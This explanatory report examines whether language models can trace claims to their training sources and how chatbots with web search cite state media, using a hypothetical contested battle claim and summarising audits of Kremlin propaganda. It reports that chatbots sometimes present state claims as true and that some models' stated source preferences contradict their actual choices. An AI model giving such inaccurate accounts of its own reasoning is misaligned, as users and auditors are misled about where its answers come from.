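This would measure how much an encyclopedia's wording adds, but not how much state-sourced text real models get from Wikipedia. For that, a researcher would have to train four versions of a model on real data:

| | Encyclopedia sentences based on state outlets kept | Those sentences removed |
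|---|---|---|
| **State outlets' own text kept** | Both routes | Direct route only |
| **State outlets' own text removed** | Encyclopedia route only | Neither route |

The difference between the two versions in the bottom row would show what the encyclopedia adds on its own. The researcher could find the sentences more easily with Wikimedia Enterprise's newer dataset, which keeps the references, but would also have to remove copies of those sentences from the rest of the corpus. Model size would be the hardest choice. Four small models would be affordable, but they might not retain a sentence about Tolmesk that a commercial model would.

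## Whether a model can name the source of what it remembers

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that no civilians died at Tolmesk, a claim that is contested because hospital records list eleven dead. If the student asks where the claim comes from, a model without web search has to answer from its weights. The table separates four abilities that the student might be asking for.

| Ability | Question | Reply that would show it |
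|---|---|---|
| Recalling the claim | Did civilians die at Tolmesk? | No |
| Knowing that it is contested | Does anyone dispute that? | Yes, hospital records list eleven dead |
| Knowing who asserts it | Who says that no civilians died? | The Karvanian state agency |
| Naming the document | Where did you learn this? | The Wikipedia article "Tolmesk" |

A model can learn the first three replies from ordinary documents that state them. Ordinary documents don't contain the fourth, because it is a fact about the model's own training.

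When a claim comes from state media, knowing who made it matters most. If a student asks for the source and the model correctly names the Wikipedia article that repeated the claim, that answer still doesn't identify the state news agency behind it.

Models may also leave out disputes they have learned about. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested which citations GPT-5.1 chose from memory for places where human authors had cited earlier scientific work. The study selected these places so that a third of the human citations contrasted with the cited work. Only 10.9 percent of the model's citations did, and web search made almost no difference. The study measured what the model wrote, which is not quite the same as what it had learned.

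### Why ordinary training leaves out the document

A model can learn to predict the next token without learning which document the text came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) say in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that this is why models cite unreliably.

Some training documents do include a title, usually at the top. That teaches the model to go from the title to the facts, but citing a source requires going from a fact to the title. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often don't learn "B is A".

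Developers also pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time. In early experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, packing led the model to associate a document's label with facts from neighbouring documents. Many facts appear in more than one document. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where in the training data a model learned a fact as an open question.

*Cite Pretrain* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86 to 91 percent of the references they gave from memory. In the paper's own test of GPT-4.1, 23 percent of the model's citations supported its claims when the questions were based on Wikipedia, and none did when they were based on Common Crawl or scientific papers.

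The zero for Common Crawl is partly due to the test's design. Where pages had missing or poor titles, the researchers had a language model write new ones, which could not have been in GPT-4.1's training data. Wikipedia's titles are easy to guess because they usually name the subject of the question. A model asked about Tolmesk could correctly cite the article "Tolmesk" without retaining any information about where it learned the claim.

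### Testing a model's account of its sources

*Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "source report" for a model's reply about where its answer came from, and treats such a report as a claim about how the model produced the answer. The paper considers cases where the model could have used either a document in the prompt or its own memory. The model might work out its report afterwards, from the document or from whether the answer fits what it already knows, or it might use traces of the source left in its internal state when it answered.

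The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal state that was linked to whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. Altering that pattern while the model answered changed which of the two it used, even when the instructions specified the other. This is evidence that models keep some track of whether they are using the prompt or their memory, but not that they keep track of which training document a memory came from.

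An auditor could test a citation that a model gives from memory by also asking it to cite a source for an invented claim. Suppose the model cites the Tolmesk article for the claim that no civilians died. The auditor then asks for the source of a statement that appears nowhere, such as that the army crossed the river in fishing boats. If the model cites the same article again, it probably chose the article by subject both times.

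### Training a model to cite its documents

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) divides methods into those that infer a claim's origin from a finished model and those that insert markers into the text before training. Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced, inserts markers:

1. Give every document an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
2. Continue pretraining an existing model on the documents with their identifiers inserted.
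3. Train the model to answer questions about half of the documents and to end each answer with the right identifier.
4. Test it on the other half, letting it produce only identifiers that exist.

The experiment used a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 100,000 short documents about invented people. An identifier that appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly, probably because the model associated it with the whole document instead of each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47.3 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. With random numbers as identifiers, the figure was 39.8 percent.

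Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it avoided the repetition and still gave reasonable results.

The model also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Copies of the Tolmesk sentence on other websites might help a model remember the claim without helping it cite the article. The experiment was simpler than real life because each fact appeared in only one document, so it had only one correct citation.

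*Cite Pretrain* tried the idea on about 390 million tokens, mostly real text. Passive indexing, which only adds the title to the end of each passage, helped little. Active indexing also has a language model write two kinds of exercises: questions about the contents of a named document, and questions whose answers must combine several documents and cite the title of each. The exercises contained about seven times as much text as the original documents.

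The table shows the percentage of citations that the researchers counted as correct for models from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Source of the documents | 7B, no training on the documents | 7B, passive indexing | 7B, active indexing | 14B, active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
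| Newly invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 30.8 |

Even in the best result, about six in ten citations were wrong. For scientific papers and invented documents, the true share of correct citations may be somewhat higher, because the researchers accepted only one document per question even if another also supported the answer.

A model can recognise a document and still fail to cite it. In a test on the invented documents alone, a 7B model with active indexing gave the right title 95.2 percent of the time when it saw the whole document, but 54.2 percent of the time when it saw only a question and its own answer. With passive indexing, more repetition raised accuracy from 27.0 to 74.6 percent when the model saw the whole document, but lowered it from 7.8 to 6.0 percent when it saw only the question and its answer.

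These experiments are small. The 390 million tokens are less than a ten-thousandth of the text used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. To limit the overhead of source-aware training, Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying it only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would be a poor choice for tracing state media, because the model could then cite the Tolmesk article but not the agency's report, even if it had trained on both.

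*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels whole datasets instead of individual documents. The model trains on each question and answer in two forms, one plain and one with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later adds the marker to a question, the model includes a tag with its answer. In tests with five datasets and two 8-billion-parameter models, the tag was correct about 96 percent of the time.

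A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters did slightly better, at about 98 percent, although it didn't help produce the answers. The tag may therefore show which dataset a question resembles rather than where the model learned the answer. Mo and colleagues turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions to rule out reliance on style, and accuracy stayed high. But the subject of each question could still have revealed the dataset.

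### Putting a page's address before its text

Metadata conditioning puts information about a document before its text during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that starts each document with its site's domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent uses plain text so that the model also works without a domain.

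Training a model with web addresses is meant to speed up learning, not to help it cite sources. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The method may have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with metadata made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short extract.

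The 90 percent method doesn't train the model to predict the address, because doing so slightly lowered its scores on other tasks. The model therefore learns to use an address but not to supply one. *Cite Pretrain* notes that such hints can steer a model's output without enabling it to cite.

An auditor could still use the addresses in reverse, by putting different ones before the words "The army retook Tolmesk" and comparing how probable the rest of the sentence becomes. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a ranking of the addresses:

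P(address | sentence) = P(sentence | address) × P(address) / P(sentence)

Suppose the probability of "without civilian casualties" is 0.60 after the agency's address, 0.30 after Wikipedia's and 0.05 after an independent newspaper's. If the three addresses were equally likely to begin with, the agency's share of the total probability is 0.60 / 0.95, or 63 percent, and Wikipedia's is 32 percent.

The agency could rank first even if the model had learned the claim only from Wikipedia, because the agency's other reports use similar language. The ranking would show who is likely to make such a claim, not which document the model learned it from. It would also work only if the model had trained on enough of the agency's pages with their web addresses attached.

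### Tracing an answer to training documents

*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The direct test would be to train the model twice, once with document D and once without it:

effect of D = P(answer | trained with D) − P(answer | trained without D)

Doing this for every document in a large corpus is impractical. Some methods estimate the effect mathematically, and others look for documents that match the answer.

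OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for exact matches. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages whose words are rarest in combination, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
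4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. The tool needs a model's full training data, so outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep that data private.

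Suppose an OLMo model repeats the Tolmesk sentence exactly. The sentence has 13 tokens, so the tool keeps the whole sentence as one passage. If the Wikipedia article and 20 copies on other sites contain that sentence, the tool shows ten of those 21 documents. The agency's report and its three reprints make the same claim in different words, so the tool doesn't find them.

If the Wikipedia editor had copied the agency's wording, 25 documents would match. The chance that a random ten included the report or one of its reprints would be

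1 − (15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (25 × 24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.89.

Ordinary rewording by an editor is therefore enough to hide the agency from this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than another method at ranking the true source first, except on very short passages.

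The trace stops at Wikipedia because the cleaned training text has no footnotes. OLMoTrace gives the original web address for most pretraining documents, so a reader can open the article and look up the footnote by hand. An editor may have since changed the source, so the reader needs the version of the article that the developer used.

Other methods look for similar meaning, so they can find a reworded source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine small models on 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, along with rewritten versions, and then tried to find the article behind each answer. They included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the fact in question. The best standard search method had a correct document in its top ten 37.3 percent of the time, and a ranking model trained for the task did so 52.2 percent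 of the time. Many of the questions were deliberately disguised, which made the sources harder to trace, but a few thousand documents are easier to search than the billions in a real corpus.

A document can match an answer without having caused it. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's results are neither causes nor citations. The corpus contains 21 copies of the Tolmesk sentence, and each is a perfect match, but removing any one would probably not change the answer.

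A document can also affect an answer without containing the claim. If the agency ends every battle report with "without civilian casualties", a model may learn to add those words when it describes any Karvanian victory. *Cite Pretrain* cites research showing that the most influential training examples need not contain the fact that the model states.

Even a reliable list of influential documents would need interpretation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that such documents may share a topic or a repeated phrase as well as a source. If most of them came from the Karvanian agency, an auditor would still have to test whether the agency's name made any difference.

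### The Tolmesk claim under each method

What each method could return depends on whether the agency's own report was in the training data.

| Method | Only Wikipedia's sentence in the data | The agency's report in the data too |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an ordinary model | Perhaps the Wikipedia article, by guessing | The article or the agency, but with no reliable link to training |
| Source-aware training | The Wikipedia article | Either document, if both have identifiers |
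| Dataset tags | The Wikipedia dataset | The agency only if its reports form a separate dataset |
| Comparing addresses | Wikipedia's address | Possibly the agency's address |
| Exact matching | The Wikipedia article and its copies | The agency's report only if the wording is the same |
| Matching by meaning | The Wikipedia article | Possibly both documents |

If the training data includes Wikipedia's sentence but not the agency's report, no method can return the report. But if the article names the agency in its text, a tracing tool that found the article would show the name.

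### Learned preferences between sources

A model that can't name its sources may still have learned to rely on some kinds of text more than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by giving famous people random aliases. Training statements linked the aliases to people, correctly if they began with one meaningless tag and incorrectly if they began with another. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training data showed which tag was reliable.

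The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without questions and answers. Its later answers relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and grew with model size. However, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better if the statements about that alias had a tag it had never seen before than if they had the reliable one.

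A dateline from the Karvanian agency might work like one of these tags, but an agency name in a deleted footnote couldn't, so the model would treat the Tolmesk sentence like any other sentence in Wikipedia.

Other experiments name the source in the prompt, so they test how models use a source they can see rather than whether they remember where a claim came from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets.

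In a second test, with real articles about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference. The cause of these preferences is unknown. The researchers checked how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora, but this didn't explain them. One set of outlets included Xinhua, CGTN, People's Daily and Global Times, but the researchers grouped that set by region, not by who controlled the newsroom.

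Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources, so that the models had no existing knowledge of them. They gave 13 models two conflicting statements, A and B, and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of choosing A:

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model chose "no deaths" with probability 0.50 when the prompt named no sources, and 0.62 when the prompt credited that claim to a government and the other claim to a social media user, the model's preference for the government source would be 0.12. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

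The experiment doesn't show whether a state news agency's name would make its claims more persuasive to a model. Its government sources were bodies such as civil registries, which people would reasonably trust on a date of birth, and it didn't compare state news agencies with independent ones. Repetition also mattered more than the type of source. When the prompt showed a social media user's statement twice, all 13 models switched from the government's statement to the user's.

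Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which sources were more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between statements. A model's claim that it gives little weight to state media therefore needs testing as much as its citations do.

Preferring reputable sources doesn't protect a model from laundered claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures media literacy in models, classes encyclopedias as trustworthy and blogs as only potentially trustworthy. A model that followed this generally sensible rule would give more weight to Wikipedia's sentence about Tolmesk than to a blog by a resident who had seen the dead, even though the sentence came from the army's own government.

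## How chatbots with web search cite and attribute state claims

If the student's chatbot can search the web, it can retrieve the Karvanian agency's report, the Wikipedia article or both, and write its answer about Tolmesk from them rather than relying on its training data. The student might see a link to the agency, a sentence that begins "According to the Karvanian state agency", or a plain statement that no civilians died.

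Eight audits from 2025 and 2026 tested how chatbots handle such sources, mostly with questions about Russia and Ukraine. Their main results range from 5 to about 70 percent of answers, partly because the audits measured different things.

Two studies counted the links in chatbots' answers. FDD asked chatbots about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan. In the ISD investigation *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked them about Ukraine in five languages.

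Most of the other studies judged what the answers said. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, jointly tested them on 15 false stories that served Russia, China or Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Greene and Shapiro used software to write thousands of questions for *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, picked subjects that mainstream media hadn't covered. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), the British think tank Demos took its claims from the Foundation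 to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked chatbots for articles from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative site.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | Languages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 13, asked repeatedly | English | Supports a false claim; cites a Pravda network site | 5%; 8% |
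| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | 15 in each language | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Cites a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | 171 | English | Cites a state-aligned source | 57% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Five leading models | 6,000 | – | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
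| RSF, in The Insider, June and August 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Vibe | Requests for sanctioned outlets' articles | – | Supplies the material | Five of six, two of them only after repeated requests |
| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI | 30 | English | Debunks a false story | About 75% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | Models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI | Prompts on 50 claims | English, French, German | Endorses a claim or treats it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
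| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 128 answers from each model | English | Repeats a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

Suppose a chatbot tells the student, "No, that is disputed. The Karvanian state agency reported no civilian deaths, but hospital records list eleven," and links to the agency's report. FDD would count this answer as citing a state-aligned source, GDI as repeating a contested claim, and NPR as a successful debunk.

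Alyukov and colleagues found that 34 of 416 chatbot answers linked to the Pravda network, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 either warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to disinformation campaigns. The rest presented the network's stories as part of "conflicting reports", which is misleading when one side has made up its story.

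The Demos result also depends on whether an answer counts as a failure when it doesn't mention that the source is under sanctions. The chatbots endorsed the claims or took them seriously in 16.6 percent of answers, and discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions in another 30.9 percent. Counting both groups as failures gives a rate of 47.5 percent. The remaining answers, about 52 percent, rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

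NPR counted an answer as successful only if it began with a correct yes or no, or with a challenge to the question's false premise. The answer also had to assess the premise or its sources accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. Google objected that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

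Meta AI gave a muddled answer when NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point and warned in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. But Le Point had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. The attribution made the answer worse because it credited a Russian fabrication to a respectable magazine.

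The RSF test concerns sanctions more than accuracy. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles from sanctioned outlets on request, with links and quotations, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), chatbots sometimes summarised the articles after finding pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Meta AI refused the requests, which RSF takes as proof that complying with the sanctions is technically possible. The test doesn't show how often chatbots cite RT to users who haven't asked for it.

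Links also matter because some readers follow them. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports Insight News Media's estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, an average of at least 12,500 visits per site per month.

### How much of FDD's 57 percent depends on Al Jazeera

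FDD's result is the highest of the link counts, and it depends heavily on classing Al Jazeera as state-aligned. FDD reports that the chatbots cited Al Jazeera "52 percent of the time" and gives a total of 228 citations. The 52 percent is probably the share of questions for which at least one of the three chatbots cited Al Jazeera. It can't be a share of answers, because three chatbots would have given 513 answers to FDD's 171 questions, and 228 citations can appear in at most 228 of them, or 44 percent.

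FDD doesn't give a total without Al Jazeera, but its numbers set a lower limit. If 57 percent of the answers cited a state-aligned source, that is about 292 answers. Even if every Al Jazeera citation was in a different answer, at least

292 − 228 = 64

answers, or 12 percent, cited some other state-aligned source. The true figure is higher if other outlets often appeared beside Al Jazeera.

Counting by question gives a higher minimum. Chatbots cited Turkey's Anadolu Agency for 37 percent of the questions about Gaza (21 questions), China Daily for 20 percent of those about Taiwan (11), and Pravda or TASS for 20 percent of the neutral questions about Ukraine (4). These groups don't overlap, so one or more chatbots cited a state-aligned outlet other than Al Jazeera for at least 36 of the 171 questions, or 21 percent. FDD has published its data, so the exact figures can be calculated.

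FDD also ended every prompt with "Cite your sources". This makes the answers easier to audit, but it probably produces more links than an ordinary question would.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Maristany de las Casas asked three kinds of question about each subject. The neutral ones included "How do European states support Ukrainian refugees?" The biased ones assumed a pro-Russian view, and the malicious ones demanded evidence for it, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. The share of answers with Russian state-attributed sources rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. Each group had only five questions, repeated across chatbots and languages, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

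The effect may be smaller for an outlet that covers a subject heavily. In FDD's test, Al Jazeera appeared for 70 percent of the neutral questions about Gaza and for 65 percent of those that favoured Israel.

Greene and Shapiro tried to make the choice of questions less arbitrary. Their software sampled documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then generated questions from both. It collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three from each model for each of the 6,000 questions. It then checked whether each answer repeated arguments from Kremlin narratives, presented the Kremlin's view of events without correction, or cited known propaganda outlets.

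*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that chatbots agreed with Kremlin narratives in less than 10 percent of their answers, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and less often when the questions were based on ordinary news. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

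Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because those audits were too small. But small size alone can't explain a consistent overstatement, since a small sample is as likely to give a figure that is too low as one that is too high. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, used only 13 prompts and found that 5 percent of answers supported false claims. Greene and Shapiro's other criticism, that earlier researchers chose their questions by unclear methods, is more convincing, because an auditor who looks for questions that make chatbots fail will get a high failure rate however many questions the audit includes.

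NPR's test had 180 answers, but they concerned only 15 false stories. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of its 75 percent result would be about 3 percentage points. If all the answers about a story succeeded or failed together, it would be √(0.75 × 0.25 / 15), or 11 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between.

No audit used a representative sample of what people ask. Google called the NPR questions "rare", and nearly all the questions in these tests probably are. The student's question about Tolmesk is rare too, but a single agency is most likely to be the only source for rare questions.

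### Questions with few independent sources

GDI deliberately chose questions that fell in data voids, where almost all the coverage came from Kremlin-aligned sites. This largely explains why its figures are so high. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim finds the sites that promote it, and there may be no fact-check to contradict them.

Alyukov and colleagues found a similar pattern. All 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network responded to ten narrow prompts, which either came from an earlier NewsGuard audit or closely matched stories that only the network had published. The other three prompts, which concerned well-known false claims, produced none. NewsGuard's audit had reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that the audit used obscure prompts, didn't publish all of them, and mixed claims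 that the chatbots repeated with claims that they identified as disinformation.

The researchers conclude that data voids explain the links better than "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with text to influence language models. However, the two explanations could both be true. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the pattern of links the researchers found. They acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose. Their results are good evidence that the network's influence is narrow, but weaker evidence about what its operators intend.

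Chatbots can also cite pro-Kremlin outlets when asked about local news. For *Experiment* (2025), the Latvian investigative centre Re:Baltica asked chatbots about pro-Kremlin activists facing prosecution in Latvia. It reported that Claude listed two Pravda network articles among its sources, and Grok listed one, along with two from Sputnik. Grok also used the Russian newspaper Izvestia when the questions were in Russian.

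Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English and four other western European languages, but all five have large independent presses. His results may not hold for a language in which state outlets supply much of the news.

Sources in one language may fill a void in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases in which the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and a chatbot found it. If a Karvanian newspaper had published the hospital records from Tolmesk, a chatbot might find them even though the student can't read Karvanian.

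NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or independent reports on those stories may have been scarce, which would have made Claude more likely both to cite state outlets and to fail.

### Four grades of attribution

In July 2026, the Russian Defence Ministry said its forces had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, and Russian state media repeated the claim. GDI says the capture never happened. It asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of the village, and the answers fell into four grades. The table also gives each grade's share of the 128 answers that each model produced on contested or false claims, calculated from GDI's percentages.

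| Grade | What Mistral said about Volnoye | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: doesn't repeat the claim | Available sources contain no evidence that Russia took the village | 30% | 29% |
| Flagged: attributes the claim and warns about it | Russia claims control, but its territorial claims are sometimes exaggerated | 42% | 14% |
| No judgement: attributes the claim without comment | According to the Russian Defence Ministry, Russian forces took the village | 8% | 23% |
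| Presented as true | Russia has taken control of the village | 20% | 34% |

The flagged row includes answers that contradicted the claim. GDI reports that, among answers that repeated the claim, 28 percent of Claude's and 48 percent of Mistral's presented it as true. The table gives these as shares of all 128 answers, which are 20 and 34 percent.

Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims about equally often, but Claude was about three times as likely to flag or contradict them, a difference that the headline figure of about 70 percent doesn't show. When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim, but it may be more useful to readers than one that doesn't repeat it, because they learn who made the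 claim and why to doubt it.

The grades correspond roughly to ways of writing the Tolmesk sentence in Wikipedia. Ordinary in-text attribution, such as "According to the Karvanian state agency", would get the "no judgement" grade. The editor's original sentence would count as presenting the claim as true, even with a footnote.

An answer can name a source and still present a state claim as fact. Mistral's worst answer about Volnoye stated without attribution that Russia had taken control, and only then mentioned the Defence Ministry, so the ministry seems merely to be announcing an established fact.

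Chatbots don't always link to their sources, and the sources they link to may not support the text. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to find where the claims came from. FDD had a similar problem in October 2025, when Claude began to refer to "general knowledge" or "training data" for some prompts. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

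FDD gives an example of links that don't match an answer. ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50 percent of the Gaza Strip, and linked to an Al Jazeera article about "no-go zones" covering 70 percent and to another page that gave 81 percent. FDD calls this a serious factual divergence. The three figures may not contradict one another, because the 81 percent included areas under displacement orders, which is different from military control. Still, a reader can't confirm the number in the answer from either link.

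### Whether chatbots recognise state outlets

A chatbot can warn a reader that a claim comes from state media only if it recognises the outlet as such. FDD gave several models a list of all the media sources in its audit and asked which were state-aligned, and the models made repeated mistakes. Claude missed Iran's Press TV, the Palestinian Authority's WAFA news agency, and This Day, a Nigerian paper that FDD links to the Chinese Communist Party. It also named Cuba's Prensa Latina, which wasn't on the list.

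Missing Press TV is a clear error, but FDD doesn't report an error rate. Whether some of the other answers are errors depends on how state-controlled media is defined. For example, FDD counts The Palestine Chronicle as a miss because of its alleged links to Hamas and Iran, but such links are not the same as a government controlling its editorial line.

Sorting a long list of names is also harder than judging a few pages while answering a question. In NPR's test, ChatGPT identified Chinese state media and affiliated accounts as the apparent source of figures for an online petition against Taiwan's president. Claude recognised the sources on Volnoye too. These examples show that models can identify some state outlets in context, but not how reliably.

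State media content is harder to recognize when other sites republish it. In the ISD investigation, when asked in German, Italian and Spanish for lists of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted on the Azerbaijani site azerbaycan.com, alongside verified sources. GDI never saw Mistral read pages from TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral presented contested claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them. Avoiding the best-known outlets doesn't help much if other sites carry the same claims. GDI also tested a longer exclusion list as a possible remedy.

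### Different products and changing answers

Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app. Researchers often send their questions through an API instead. FDD repeated part of its test through APIs and got fewer state-aligned sources:

- For neutral questions about Gaza, the models cited Anadolu twice through the API and 14 times in the chat interface.
- Al Jazeera appeared for 45 percent of questions about Gaza through the API, compared with 70 percent in the chat interface.
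- The models cited Pravda about a fifth as often through the API.

FDD couldn't explain the gap. It might come from differences in the models, search tools or information about the user. An automated audit as large as Greene and Shapiro's presumably used APIs, so part of the difference between its results and FDD's could have the same cause.

API tests may also make chatbots look worse. Demos tested models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, which are smaller than OpenAI's and Mistral's leading models. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice as evidence for the claim that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat for its troops and shops. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model and had never offered it in ChatGPT. Mistral said that Demos had tested a raw model rather than its finished product, which has built-in reasoning.

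The same chatbot can also answer differently from one attempt to the next, as Mistral did about Volnoye. Alyukov and colleagues ran each prompt in four instances of every chatbot at two locations. On average, two instances of Gemini differed 17 percent of the time on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. Auditors who ask each question only once can't distinguish this variation from real differences between models.

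NPR also searched for the same 30 questions on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex to compare chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise use. A search engine failed only if every relevant result on its first page uncritically repeated false information. Even by this lenient standard, search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and search results, although Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, while Bing's usually failed to.

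NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at largely similar rates to those at which search results listed them. FDD describes cases that seem to contradict this, such as Claude citing Pravda for casualty figures in Ukraine when the first 100 Google results included no Pravda pages. But FDD picked out these cases because they were surprising, whereas NPR compared results for all its questions.

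### Retrieval in territorial disputes

Li and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the documents a model received, which audits of commercial chatbots can't do. They used 720 questions, in several languages, about 251 disputed territories. The model had to say which country a territory such as Crimea belonged to. It answered without documents, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from the state media of the countries involved.

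The researchers tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the language and the range of the documents, which gave eight combinations of model and setting for Wikipedia and 16 for state media. They then compared the models' English answers with an answer key based on Wikipedia.

| Documents retrieved | Agreement with the key rose | Little change | Agreement fell |
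|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| State media | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

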